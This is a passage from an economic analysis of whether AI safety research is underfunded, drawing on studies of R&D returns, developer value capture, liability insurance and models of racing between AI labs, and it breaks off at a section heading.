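Safety research resembles government research in that much of it is basic and researchers often publish the results. *The Returns to Government R&D* (Fieldhouse and Mertens, 2023) estimates the return on American government research from changes in the budgets that Congress approved. Governments may spend more on research when the economy is doing well or a technology looks promising, so a simple comparison of spending and growth would mislead. Fieldhouse and Mertens therefore selected changes from the postwar budgets of five large agencies that were largely unexpected and had little to do with the state of the economy. They tracked productivity for up to 15 years after each change.

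When civilian research raised the government's R&D stock by 1 percent, business productivity eventually rose by about 0.2 percent. The effect became clear only after eight years or more. Some of it came from new schools, roads and other public works that followed the research spending. Excluding these left an effect of about 0.11 percent. Since the government's R&D stock is worth only about 6 percent of GDP, even this small effect implies a very high return. In the main estimates, each dollar of R&D stock raised annual output by $1.40 to $2.10.

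To compare an annual return with a cost, we must first convert the return into a total benefit. Knowledge goes out of date, so keeping a dollar's worth of R&D in place requires continual spending. Official US estimates are that government R&D loses about 16 percent of its value a year. With an interest rate of 7 percent and the preferred estimate of a 171 percent annual return, the total benefit per dollar spent is 1.71 / (0.07 + 0.16), or $7.43.

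The same conversion makes the fourfold gap between the social and private returns on companies' R&D less certain. The social return of 57.7 percent comes to $2.50 per dollar spent, but the private return of 13.6 percent comes to only 59 cents, which would mean that companies lose money on research. Either the estimate of the private return is too low, or companies' knowledge stays useful for longer than the conversion assumes. If companies break even on the last dollar they spend, the multiplier is 2.5 instead of 4. But Lucking and colleagues mention an argument that society's knowledge barely depreciates, because an idea that no longer gives one company an advantage can still be useful to everyone. With no depreciation, the social benefit would be $8.20 per dollar.

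Studies of particular grant programmes also support the view that spillovers are large, but measure them less completely. *The Social Returns to Public R&D* (Fieldhouse and Mertens, 2025) reviews several. Azoulay and colleagues used the funding rules of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, and found that its grants led to more patents at drug and biotechnology companies. Another study found that within 15 years, about 7 percent of NIH grants led directly to a patent and about 33 percent produced results that patents drew on indirectly. Much of the benefit evidently reached people other than the grant holder.

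Myers and Lanahan studied Department of Energy research grants to small companies. The total value of the resulting patents was two to four times what the companies captured, which is consistent with the estimates for private R&D. Patents are a poor measure for safety research, though, because a lab that wants others to adopt a method may publish it instead of patenting it.

National estimates also leave out benefits abroad. De Souza, Fieldhouse and colleagues calculate in *The Effects of U.S. Public R&D on Global Growth* that the worldwide return on American civilian research is roughly twice the domestic return. Doubling $7.43 gives about $15 per dollar. AI safety research probably has similar benefits abroad, since developers in any country can use a published method and an AI accident can cross borders.

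### Research whose product nobody sells

All of these estimates infer the value of research from sales, patents or growth. Safety research mainly prevents harm, and most of that benefit never appears in those figures. In the earlier monitoring example, a study based on company accounts would at best count the $32 million the four labs saved and miss the $28 million in losses the public avoided. It would put the total benefit at four times the lab's own gain instead of seven and a half times.

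The benefits of preventing rare disasters are even harder to detect. Suppose a research programme removes a 1 percent annual chance of an accident that would destroy a tenth of a country's output. The programme is worth an average of 0.1 percent of output a year. Even without it, there is an 82 percent chance that 20 years would pass with no such accident, so an economist who compared growth with and without the research over that period would most likely find no benefit.

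Economists have applied these methods to defence research, whose purpose is largely to prevent attacks. Fieldhouse and Mertens found no reliable effect of defence research on productivity. They suggest that secrecy limits what companies can learn from it, that more of the money goes to developing products, and that the benefits may take longer than 15 years to appear. Security is not sold, and productivity statistics do not include it, so this result does not show that defence research is worthless. Similarly, if economists found that AI safety research had no effect on productivity, they would learn little about its value.

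Pollution control is a more ordinary example of the same problem. Suppose engineers develop a filter that costs power stations $100 million a year to run and prevents $500 million of illness. The stations now use more labour and equipment to produce the same electricity, so their measured productivity falls. Society is $400 million a year better off, before counting the cost of the research. Without a law or a tax on pollution, power companies also have little reason to buy the filter, so the inventor's private return depends on environmental policy as much as on the invention's quality. Measured returns would make this research look like a waste of money, and the error grows with the amount of pollution the filter removes.

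Putting a dollar value on such benefits can change the estimated return substantially, as medical research shows. Jones and Summers estimate that health accounts for 20 to 30 percent of American R&D. Their basic calculation includes this cost but not the value of longer lives. When they remove the cost of health research, the average benefit rises from $13.30 per dollar for all R&D to between $16.70 and $19.00 for the remainder. When they keep the cost and add the value of longer lives, the average benefit of all R&D is between $15.80 and $31.90 per dollar, depending on how much people value survival and how fast health improves.

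The spread is much wider for medical research alone. If health is a quarter of R&D and research gets credit for all the gains in life expectancy, the assumptions behind those two totals imply that the longer lives are worth about $10 or $74 per dollar of health research. Clean water and anti-smoking campaigns also lengthened lives, though Jones and Summers point out that both relied on earlier research. Productivity data can't show which figure is right, because the difference comes from the dollar value assigned to longer life.

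Medical researchers can count deaths before and after a new treatment, and air monitors can measure how much pollution a filter removes. Some AI harms, such as fraud, security breaches and bad medical advice, also happen often enough for researchers to count them and test whether a safety method reduces them. Researchers can't do this for catastrophes that AI has not yet caused, so measured returns on ordinary R&D are most useful for valuing safety research that improves everyday products, and almost useless for valuing research on catastrophic risk.

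The choice of comparison also matters, because capability research has spillovers too. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation affects the economy, normally calculates how much a society should invest in AI to maximize long-run consumption. An optional setting lets users specify a gap between the private and social returns on R&D in AI software and hardware, which lowers investment below the social optimum.

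That wedge supports more AI research in general. If safety and capability research both had a multiplier of 4, and nobody counted the harm from AI, both budgets should quadruple, and safety's share of AI R&D would stay at 3 percent, the middle estimate for 2026. Ordinary R&D estimates don't justify a larger share, which would require a reason to think that safety research has larger uncounted benefits than capability research, or that capability research has larger uncounted costs.

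### Which spending the multiplier applies to

If the return on an extra dollar halves each time spending doubles, the current benefit per extra dollar equals the factor by which spending would have to grow before another dollar produced only a dollar of benefit. Under this assumption, the main estimates compare as follows.

| Estimate | Calculation | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Bloom and colleagues, private R&D | 55.0% / 20.7% | 2.7 |
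| Lucking and colleagues, private R&D | 57.7% / 13.6% | 4.2 |
| The same, if companies break even and knowledge depreciates | 57.7% / 23% | 2.5 |
| Jones and Williams, company R&D | 30% / 7% | 4.3 |
| Jones and Summers, all R&D, marginal | $13.30 × 0.68 | 9.0 |
| The same, counting machines and buildings | $4.00 × 0.68 | 2.7 |
| Fieldhouse and Mertens, civilian government R&D | 171% / 23% | 7.4 |

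A reasonable range for the multiplier is 2.5 to 9, with 4 as a working figure. The two studies agree on 4 partly by luck, because Jones and Williams start from a social return about half as high as the one Lucking and colleagues found and divide it by a benchmark that is also about half as high. Using 4 also assumes that returns halve each time spending doubles. If returns fell more slowly, the multiplier would be higher.

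The multiplier of 4 applies only to research that companies do for profit, because that is the research the gap between private and social returns describes. It does not apply to money from foundations and governments, or to anything the labs spend beyond the profit-maximising amount. In the middle estimate for 2026, the five largest labs account for $3.3 billion of the $3.7 billion in total safety spending, but nobody outside the labs knows how much of the $3.3 billion is commercial. The table shows the optimum if all of it is commercial and if only half is, with the underfunding ratio in brackets.

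| Multiplier | All lab spending is commercial | Half is commercial |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | $8 billion (2.2) | $4 billion (1.1) |
| 4 | $13 billion (3.6) | $7 billion (1.8) |
| 9 | $30 billion (8.0) | $15 billion (4.0) |

The multipliers of 7.4 and 9 fit this table less well than the others. Fieldhouse and Mertens measured the benefit of adding to existing government spending, and Jones and Summers combined public and private R&D, so neither figure describes the point at which a company would stop investing on its own. The figures are more useful as evidence that basic, openly published research can have a higher return than a typical company project.

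These results leave out most of the harm that safety research prevents, but they may still overstate its returns, because safety research may differ from ordinary R&D in other ways. Some of it may help labs build more capable and more dangerous systems, some may only improve a lab's image, and some may produce methods that nobody adopts. The published returns are also averages over several decades of fairly steady research, while AI labs' budgets have grown several times over within a few years. If the supply of good safety projects has not kept up, the next dollar could return much less than the historical average.

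The optimal level of spending could be higher than these results, because a small reduction in the chance of a catastrophe could be worth more than all the commercial benefits combined. The results are most useful as an estimate for someone who expects AI to cause no unusual harm and sees safety research as one more kind of product development. Under those assumptions, optimal spending in the middle case is roughly $7 billion to $13 billion a year, about two to four times current spending.

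## Estimating how much of the value a developer captures

The multiplier of 4 for ordinary R&D implies that a company captures about a quarter of its research's value to society. For AI safety research, the share ranges widely, from most of the value when a developer stops its chatbot from inventing refund policies to almost none when one of its researchers proves a theorem about how advanced AI systems form goals.

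### Benefits inside and outside the company

Safety research pays a developer when it makes a product reliable enough for cautious customers such as banks and hospitals, or when it prevents incidents that would lead to refunds, lawsuits and repairs. It also protects the developer's reputation and can help win regulators' approval. Approval is worth money only where the law requires it. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that most risk management was still voluntary, although a few jurisdictions had begun to require some practices by law.

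Other benefits go to rivals and the public, as in the monitoring example. A company also can't lose more than it owns, so its owners gain as much from preventing a disaster just large enough to bankrupt it as from preventing one ten times as large.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* classifies accidents by size and by whether the victims are customers. Companies have the strongest commercial reason to prevent small, frequent accidents that hurt customers, who can notice the problem and leave, and the weakest to prevent rare disasters that hurt outsiders.

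The same distinction gives a rough ranking of research. The shares below are assumptions. The ratio is one divided by the share, which is correct if marginal returns halve each time spending doubles and only profit-seeking developers fund the research.

| Research | Who gains most | Share the developer keeps | Underfunding ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence against jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules) | The developer and its business customers | 50% | 2 |
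| Monitoring of AI agents | Customers, rivals and the public | 13% | 7.5 |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Governments, rivals and the public | 10% | 10 |
| Basic alignment theory | Future developers and the public | 2% | 50 |

Jailbreak defence ranks highest because failures are public and embarrassing, and because a developer can keep the details of its filter secret. Tests for dangerous capabilities may cost the developer money, since a bad result can delay a launch. Theory ranks lowest because researchers usually publish it, and any product that uses it may be many years away.

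### Nordhaus's 2.2 percent

Two percent is close to an estimate for innovation in general. The economist William Nordhaus calculated that innovators in American business since the Second World War have captured about 2.2 percent of the total value of their innovations, according to *Who Gains from Innovation?*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research. Customers received most of the rest through lower prices.

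The figure is low because the innovator starts with a small share of the value and imitation quickly erodes it. Suppose an innovation is worth $100 a year to society forever. The innovator earns $7 in the first year, and that profit then shrinks by 20 percent a year. With a discount rate of 9 percent, the innovator's profits are worth about $24 today and the whole innovation about $1,110, so the innovator captures about 2.2 percent of the value.

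If we treated 2.2 percent as the developer's share of the benefit from the next dollar spent, the social return would be $45 per dollar. That is five times the highest marginal return among the main estimates for ordinary R&D. Nordhaus compared profits with all productivity gains, including those that no research budget paid for, so his average is a poor guide to the share a developer would capture from the next project. It is better evidence of how quickly competitors erode an innovator's profits.

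High share prices are not proof of a high capture rate. In Nordhaus's example, investors could have justified a $6 trillion rise in the value of "new economy" companies in the late 1990s if those companies captured 90 percent of the value they created. Their market value rose by nearly that much. AI labs' valuations may likewise reflect hopes of capturing value that will eventually go to customers.

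### Research that pays off late

*Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2015) uses cancer drugs to study how delay affects private research. Companies usually patent a drug before they test it on patients, and the patent runs for 20 years from filing. A trial for early-stage cancer may have to follow patients for many years to show that the drug extends their lives, which leaves little time to sell it under patent.

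The economists found that companies ran fewer trials for cancers whose patients survive longer. Two comparisons suggest that the delay was responsible. The pattern was weaker among publicly funded trials and for blood cancers, where regulators accept earlier signs of success, such as blood counts, in place of survival. The economists estimated that Americans diagnosed with cancer in 2003 lost about 890,000 years of life because of the missing research.

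AI labs rely less on patents, but they too may discount distant benefits more heavily than society does. Suppose a safety method will save a lab $100 million and benefit nobody else. The lab discounts the future at 15 percent a year and society at 5 percent. If the saving comes in two years, it is worth $76 million to the lab today and $91 million to society. If it comes in 15 years, it is worth $12 million to the lab and $48 million to society. The longer delay alone reduces the lab's valuation from 83 to 26 percent of society's.

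The blood-cancer result suggests a partial remedy. With a trustworthy early test of whether a method would work on much more capable models, developers could build a reputation or win a contract from long-term research sooner.

### A model provider and its customers

Tsoy models who pays for safety when one provider sells a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. The provider first decides how much safety training to do, then negotiates a fee with each agency. Each agency can add its own safety training before the agencies compete for travellers. Only the agencies bear the direct cost of accidents, but the provider still has a reason to invest in safety because it can charge more for a safer model.

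An agency's cost per sale is

a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

Here k is the amount of safety data the agency adds and n is the amount the provider uses. The provider's data suits the agency's business less well, so ρ is below 1. The cost of avoidable accidents is b, β describes how quickly more data prevents them, and a covers everything else. Each agency aims for a total safety level of

(βbA / λ)^(1/(1+β))

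where λ is the price of data and A measures how strongly the agency's profit responds to its costs. If the provider's training falls short of that level, the agency makes up the difference. If the provider has already reached it, the agency adds nothing.

Competition makes A larger than it would be if the industry acted as one company, because an agency with lower costs takes customers from its rivals. The industry as a whole gains nothing from that shift. With five agencies selling close substitutes (0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1) and β equal to 1, each agency chooses a safety level 1.9 times the one that would maximise the industry's profit, but only 9 percent above the one that would be best for buyers and sellers together. Tsoy's main measure of welfare leaves out the harm that accidents do to customers, and including it could eliminate even that 9 percent excess.

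More competitors can also reduce safety, because each agency sells less and so saves less money by preventing accidents. In the same example, going from two agencies to five lowers the level of safety each one chooses by about 20 percent.

The provider underinvests in safety because it must share the gains with the agencies. If it has as much bargaining power as they do and charges a flat subscription, it receives half the value of a safer model. In that case, when ρ is 0.5 and the agencies also invest, it uses only a quarter of the safety data that would maximise the industry's profit. If it charges by the amount of text processed, its share falls to 35 percent and its investment to 13 percent of the level that would maximise the industry's profit. The agencies would gain by jointly paying the provider to invest more, but each negotiates alone.

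In this example the provider's underinvestment wastes money, because five agencies each buy data that the provider could have bought once, but it doesn't make the product less safe. An audit of the provider's model may therefore improve safety less than it appears to. Suppose each agency wants a safety level of 100 and the provider supplies 40, so each agency adds 60. If a regulator forces the provider up to 70, each agency cuts its contribution to 30 and the total stays at 100. Travellers are safer only if the regulator requires more than 100 from the provider or sets a minimum above 100 for the agencies' finished products.

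Fines raise b, the cost of avoidable accidents. Doubling b would raise the safety level that agencies choose by 41 percent. It would also lower profits, and a severe enough penalty could lead agencies not to use the model at all. Moving existing liability from the agencies to the provider would change nothing, because the provider would recover the cost through higher fees. New liability encourages investment if training can prevent most of the accidents. If it can't, the liability mainly makes the market smaller and less profitable, which can reduce investment.

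These results apply to ordinary errors, such as bad legal advice about a cancelled booking. Tsoy assumes that regulators enforce their rules perfectly and excludes catastrophic risks. In an extension with several providers, fees are lower but safety investment is the same, so the model does not describe a race between labs.

### Damage larger than the company

Economists call a company judgment-proof when it doesn't have enough money to compensate everyone it might harm. Suppose a lab is worth $500 billion, and a research programme would cut the annual chance of a particular accident from 0.2 to 0.1 percent. Courts would make the lab pay for all the damage until its money ran out.

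| Damage from the accident | Annual benefit to society | Annual benefit to the lab | Lab's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | $20 million | $20 million | 100% |
| $500 billion | $500 million | $500 million | 100% |
| $5 trillion | $5 billion | $500 million | 10% |
| $50 trillion | $50 billion | $500 million | 1% |

In the last two rows, a programme that cost $1 billion a year would be an excellent investment for society, but the lab would lose money on it. Stricter liability would not help in those cases, because the lab already stands to lose everything. It could help with smaller accidents, where the lab's real share is often below 100 percent because victims can't prove which company's model harmed them. The lab's share would also fall if its owners expected a government rescue.

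*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* considers whether AI companies could pay for $20 billion of damage, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. In 2025 the largest technology companies clearly could, while several startups probably could not. The article concludes that limited liability is a smaller problem than others in the industry, such as safety research tending to benefit competitors. That conclusion is reasonable for a $20 billion accident, especially since Anthropic's revenue has now reached $17 billion in a single quarter, but it is much less convincing for accidents that cost trillions.

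Owners may be more careful than the table implies if they value the company for reasons other than money. They may be less careful if poor sales are more likely than an accident to bankrupt the company. The article describes research by Evans and Gilpatric, who found that companies neglect precautions in this situation. For example, a startup that will run out of money within a year has little reason to worry about a disaster that might happen in ten years.

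### Compulsory insurance

The same article, whose author works for an AI insurance company, argues that governments should require the leading developers to insure against catastrophes. An insurer that covers all of them gains whenever any of them becomes safer, so it has a reason to pay for research that no single developer would fund. American car insurers did something similar when they jointly financed an institute that crash-tests vehicles. Nuclear operators own a mutual insurer that uses safety inspections to set their premiums.

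The proposal would apply to a few developers and to named catastrophes, with at least about $2 billion of cover for each developer. Insurers could not exclude biological weapons or attacks on infrastructure, as they normally do. Developers could not insure themselves through a subsidiary, since that would leave their incentives unchanged. Ideally they would form a mutual insurer. If they refused, the government would make existing insurers provide the cover jointly.

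Premiums might raise a useful amount of money for safety research. Insurers told the author they would charge 6 to 10 percent of the maximum payout for smaller policies of this kind. At 10 percent, five developers with $2 billion of cover each would together pay $1 billion a year. If the mutual spent a tenth of that on safety research, it would add $100 million a year, about 3 percent of current spending.

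The payout limit weakens the argument, however. In an accident that cost $500 billion, the mutual would pay $2 billion, or 0.4 percent. It would have a good reason to prevent accidents, but little reason to stop a large one from becoming enormous or to fund new ways of building AI that its members don't yet use.

Insurers can also reduce their losses without making anyone safer. Some cyber insurers have helped clients hire lawyers who keep damaging information out of court. The article therefore recommends clear, strict liability, under which a developer pays whether or not anyone proves negligence. It also notes that insurers have priced unfamiliar risks badly, as they did with terrorism before 2001. Insurance does not guarantee good safety practice either, since American nuclear plant operators had liability insurance before the Three Mile Island accident.

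### What a country leaves out

Governments can pay for research that companies neglect, but each government mainly answers to its own residents. The economist Paul Samuelson's general rule for a public good is to add up what everyone would pay for a little more of it, and keep spending until that total equals the cost of that extra amount. For a safety method that developers everywhere can use, the total includes what people in every country would pay.

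The United States produces about 26 percent of world output. If countries benefit in proportion to their output, Americans receive 26 cents of each dollar of benefit. A government that counted only those 26 cents would stop spending when the next dollar still produced about $3.85 of benefit worldwide. If marginal returns halved with each doubling of spending, the globally optimal level of spending would be about 3.8 times what that government spent. If each doubling cut marginal returns to a quarter, it would be about twice as much.

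| Government | Share of world benefit | Underfunding ratio |
|---|---|---|
| United States, by output | 26% | 3.8 |
| United States, by population | 4% | 25 |
| A country with 3 percent of world output | 3% | 33 |

Population is a better measure than output of a country's share of the benefits if the research mainly saves lives and every life counts equally. With either measure, other governments' contributions would not fill the gap. Suppose the global optimum is $100 billion a year and the United States already spends $26 billion, based on its share of output. A smaller country that would gain about 12 cents from one more dollar of spending would contribute nothing. The total would stay at $26 billion, even though every country would be better off if all agreed to contribute.

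Real budgets don't follow this pattern. Britain's AI Security Institute has had almost nine times the budget of its American counterpart, although the American economy is far larger. At least for these two bodies, political attention seems to influence budgets more than a careful count of national benefits does.

The calculation also assumes that research is as useful abroad as at home. If a government keeps a method secret or foreign developers ignore it, a larger share of the benefit stays at home and the ratio falls. The worldwide return on ordinary American civilian research is only about twice the domestic return, which implies a ratio of about 2.

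### The case that customers already pay for safety

Much safety work also makes products better, so competition may already reward it. A developer that stopped its models from making things up would win customers from its rivals. Insurers such as Munich Re and Chubb have begun to cover some AI failures, and several developers promise to pay their customers' legal costs in copyright disputes. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that in 2025 published or updated plans for managing the risks of advanced models. Tsoy's agencies even spend more on safety than is good for their industry.

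All of this evidence is weaker for serious harm than for everyday faults. Customers can compare how often chatbots invent facts, but a business can't easily judge whether a model might help someone attack a power grid. A company can easily publish a plan, and may do so to avoid regulation. A more direct test would be to see whether buyers pay extra for a model that is less likely to harm outsiders but otherwise identical.

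Available evidence suggests that labs neglect rare disasters more than everyday faults. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* cites a survey in which 70 percent of machine learning researchers wanted society to give safety research more or much more priority. Fewer chose "much more" when the question's examples included everyday problems such as biased decisions. The article also cites news reports that labs rushed tests for dangerous capabilities or finished them after release. Researchers' opinions and a handful of incidents can't show how large the neglect is.

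Combining the four kinds of research in the first table shows how much the disagreement matters. Suppose 60 percent of the labs' commercial safety spending goes to jailbreak defence and similar product work, 25 percent to monitoring, 14 percent to tests for dangerous capabilities and 1 percent to theory. Multiplying each part by its ratio and adding the results gives an optimum of about 5 times current commercial spending. Averaging the developers' shares first and then dividing would give only 2.9 times, because the average obscures the research with the largest shortfalls.

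If all $3.3 billion of the labs' safety spending is commercial, the optimum is about $16 billion a year, or 4.4 times what everyone now spends. If half is commercial, the optimum is about $8 billion a year, or 2.2 times current spending.

If developers capture the full value of product work, the multiplier falls only from 5.0 to 4.4. Doubling their share of the value of monitoring, testing and theory instead would lower it to 3.1. The estimate therefore depends mainly on the developer's share for these three kinds of research, where customers can see the least.

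## Adding the effect of competition between developers

The estimate so far assumes that a developer sets its safety budget by comparing the cost of research with the losses it would avoid. A developer in a race also risks letting a rival reach the next breakthrough first when it moves computing power from capability to safety. If being first brings a large reward and one company's accident harms all of them, each company may spend less on safety than an equally selfish company with no rivals.

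### The race to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes n teams that each want to build the first very powerful AI. Each team draws a capability at random between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team, where e measures the enmity between teams. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

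Suppose no team knows how capable it or anyone else is. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth se. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which happens with probability 1/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss:

s = μ / (en)

The probability of disaster with n teams is therefore 1 − μ/(en), or zero when μ is at least en. With μ and e both equal to 1, it is 50 percent for two teams and 80 percent for five. If two teams halve their enmity, e, to 0.5, both take full precautions.

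The race also hurts the teams. With two teams and full enmity, each wins half the time when both choose the same level of safety, so if both took full precautions, each team's expected payoff would double from 0.25 to 0.5. A team without rivals would choose full safety out of self-interest.

In this race, the risk of disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent if the two teams learn their own capabilities, or each other's. When everyone's capabilities are public, the leader takes fewer precautions the closer its nearest rival is. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) likewise finds that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead makes victory much more likely. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development,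 and those who fell behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option.

Armstrong's model treats safety as a precaution rather than as knowledge. No team does research or learns from another, and the only drawback of precautions is that they slow a team down. We can use the model to explain why a race lowers safety effort, but not to work out a research budget.

### More firms, more speed

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. Resources put into speed improve a firm's chance of being first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do most cognitive work at least as well as people. Resources put into safety lower the risk of catastrophe but delay AGI. In the model, when the same total resources are split among more firms, each firm puts a larger share into speed,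 so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they keep racing even though each expects reaching AGI to do it more harm than good. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she teaches, that a catastrophe hurts a firm whether or not it takes part in the race, so it may as well try to win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) similarly argues that a developer gains no protection by waiting if catastrophe is equally likely whoever moves first.

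Giving each firm more resources always speeds up the arrival of AGI. When there are fewer firms than the critical number, it can also make AGI safer, because firms have something to lose and spend part of the money on safety, but when there are more, it makes AGI more dangerous. A government that subsidised AI developers in general could therefore raise or lower the risk, depending on how many were racing.

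A model of this kind could in principle produce an optimal safety budget, because safety in it depends on what firms spend. That budget would depend on how much one firm's findings protect its rivals. Splitting the industry wastes less safety research when findings protect everyone than when each firm has to learn everything for itself.

### Discounting, shared danger and the prize

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates three reasons to hurry and quantifies each. In its model, three labs pass through a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power goes to capability research. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three.

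Gan asks how much one more month of delay would have to reduce danger before a lab accepted it. Danger is the cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly rates at which catastrophe could strike, so a hurdle of 1 percent means that a month's delay must lower that sum by 0.01. The hurdle for a racing lab is

r + (N − 1)r + κ(N − 1)π

where r is the monthly discount rate, N is the number of labs, π is the share of the industry's value that goes to the winner as a prize, and κ is how much a head start improves a lab's odds of winning it.

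| Reason to hurry | Calculation | Percent a month |
|---|---|---|
| Money is worth more sooner | r | 0.25 |
| Other labs bear part of the danger | 2 × 0.25 | 0.50 |
| The prize | 0.075 × 2 × 0.5 | 7.5 |
| **Total** | | **8.3** |

The middle term arises because each lab counts only a third of the danger its research adds, so it demands three times the reduction that the industry as a whole would. A rule that set the same research share for every lab would leave only the first term, since no lab could get ahead of the others.

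| | Compute for capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| The same labs with no prize for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Removing the prize first closes 91 percent of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule. If each lab already has to count all the danger it adds, removing the prize closes only 39 percent of the gap. The order matters because a lab that ignores two-thirds of the danger gives three times as much weight to the prize. Averaged over both orders, the prize accounts for 65 percent of the gap. When Gan lowers the probability of catastrophe at full speed from 75 to 25 percent, the average falls to 44 percent.

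Gan inferred the prize term, κ, rather than measuring it. He assumed that labs put half their compute into capability research, and set κ to the value that makes that choice rational. The more dangerous Gan assumes AI to be, the larger the prize must be to explain why labs don't slow down. The full hurdle is 11 times the hurdle without a prize when the assumed probability of catastrophe is 75 percent, but only about 2.3 times when it is 25 percent. At about 12 percent the two hurdles are equal, and no prize is needed to explain the labs' speed. Surveys of AI researchers give median probabilities of 5 to 10 percent, although these aren't conditional on a full-speed takeoff and so should be somewhat lower than estimates that are.

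Safety knowledge builds up in this model and makes every later system less dangerous. Each lab learns for itself. Half of its learning needs no dedicated compute, and the other half grows with the square root of the share of compute it gives to safety. Gan fixes that share at 5 percent. If a lab could choose the share, it would move all of its customer compute into safety, because serving customers earns nothing in the model. The model can therefore explain speed but can't yield an optimal safety budget, which Gan takes up in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. The common rule is not a social optimum either, because it maximises the labs' joint payoff and ignores everyone else's losses.

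The model suggests that racing labs would offset part of the benefit of better safety research by speeding up. If researchers learned 25 percent more from each month of safety research and labs kept to their old speed, the risk would fall from 75 to 63 percent. With labs speeding up in response, it would fall only to 66 percent. For larger improvements, the faster pace would cancel up to a third of the reduction in risk. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, which presents another model of the trade-off between safety and performance, similarly warns that technical safety research alone may not be enough.

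This limits what audits can achieve. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement to monitor and audit their models that sets no limit on speed. Gan considers a case in which such audits raise every lab's safety share from 5 to 25 percent. Labs then increase capability research from 50 to 75 percent of compute, and the probability of catastrophe is 54 percent, compared with 4 percent under the same safety share and a common rule on speed.

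### When two firms hold back without a government

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) are more hopeful about voluntary restraint. In their model, two firms each choose a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and can change it at any moment. A safety threshold advances at a fixed speed g, also between 0 and 1. Once the more capable firm passes the threshold, a disaster becomes possible, which would end both firms' profits. A firm's profit grows at rate α as its own capability rises and shrinks at rate β as its rival's capability rises.

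The firms pace themselves by advancing together no faster than safety does. If one firm is behind, it races to catch up while the leader decides when to wait. Whether this works depends on the effective hazard, a single rate that summarises how dangerous it is to race ahead of safety.

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race, and neither can trust the other to keep pace with safety.
- Between that level and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both stable. Each firm does what it expects its rival to do.
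- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is stable and constant racing is not, because even a firm whose rival always races gains by slowing down for a while.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If g rises to 0.9, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2. If the hazard is a constant 0.3 whenever the leader is ahead of safety, the firms race when safety is slow (g = 0.5) and pace themselves when it is fast (g = 0.9). Faster safety research could therefore make restraint profitable, a benefit that Gan's racing labs never get.

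Neither firm in this model pays for safety progress, and both can use all of it. Since g costs nothing, we cannot use the model to work out how much anyone should spend to raise it. To set a budget, an economist would have to add to the model the cost of each increase in g and the harm to people outside the two firms.

Secrecy can undermine restraint, because a firm that hides new capabilities until it releases them can build a lead before its rival responds. At intermediate hazards, pacing survives only if that delay is short enough, and Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators inside the labs could shorten it. Firms in their model can react to what they see, so each has a reason not to start a race. Armstrong's teams choose their precautions only once, so Armstrong's result that information is dangerous does not contradict this. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) similarly argues that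 racing makes a rival AGI developer more likely to race, so it may not serve a developer's own interests.

### Two labs and a planner

Unlike these models, a small invented example can give an optimal budget for safety research. In it, two identical labs each divide $21 billion a year between capability and safety. Each lab's safety research makes only its own systems safer, but an accident at either lab hurts both labs and the public. When a lab spends s billion dollars on safety, its next dollar prevents 10/s dollars of expected harm. The lab would have borne 20 percent of that harm, its rival 20 percent and the public 60 percent.

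A dollar of capability research produces one dollar of value, which the lab keeps. It also raises the lab's chance of winning an $80 billion prize. That chance equals the lab's share of the two labs' total spending on capability. If each lab spends x billion dollars, one more dollar from either raises that lab's expected prize by 80/(4x) dollars.

A racing lab compares its own gain from safety, 2/s, with what it gives up, 1 + 80/(4x). At s = 1 and x = 20, both equal 2, so each lab spends $1 billion on safety. The planner counts all of the harm and ignores the prize, because one lab wins it whatever happens. It therefore sets 10/s equal to 1 and spends $10 billion on safety at each lab.

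| Who decides | Harm counted | Prize counted | Safety spending per lab | Planner's level divided by this |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two racing labs | The lab's own | Yes | $1 billion | 10 |
| Two labs with no prize | The lab's own | No | $2 billion | 5 |
| One owner of both labs | Both labs' | No | $4 billion | 2.5 |
| A planner | Everyone's | No | $10 billion | 1 |

Competition halves what a selfish lab would spend on safety. If the prize doubled to $160 billion, each lab would spend about $0.7 billion, and the underfunding ratio would rise from 10 to about 15.

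The example assumes that capability research does no harm. If each capability dollar also caused 20 cents of expected harm, the planner would value it at 80 cents and raise safety spending to $12.5 billion per lab.

### Adding the race without counting harm twice

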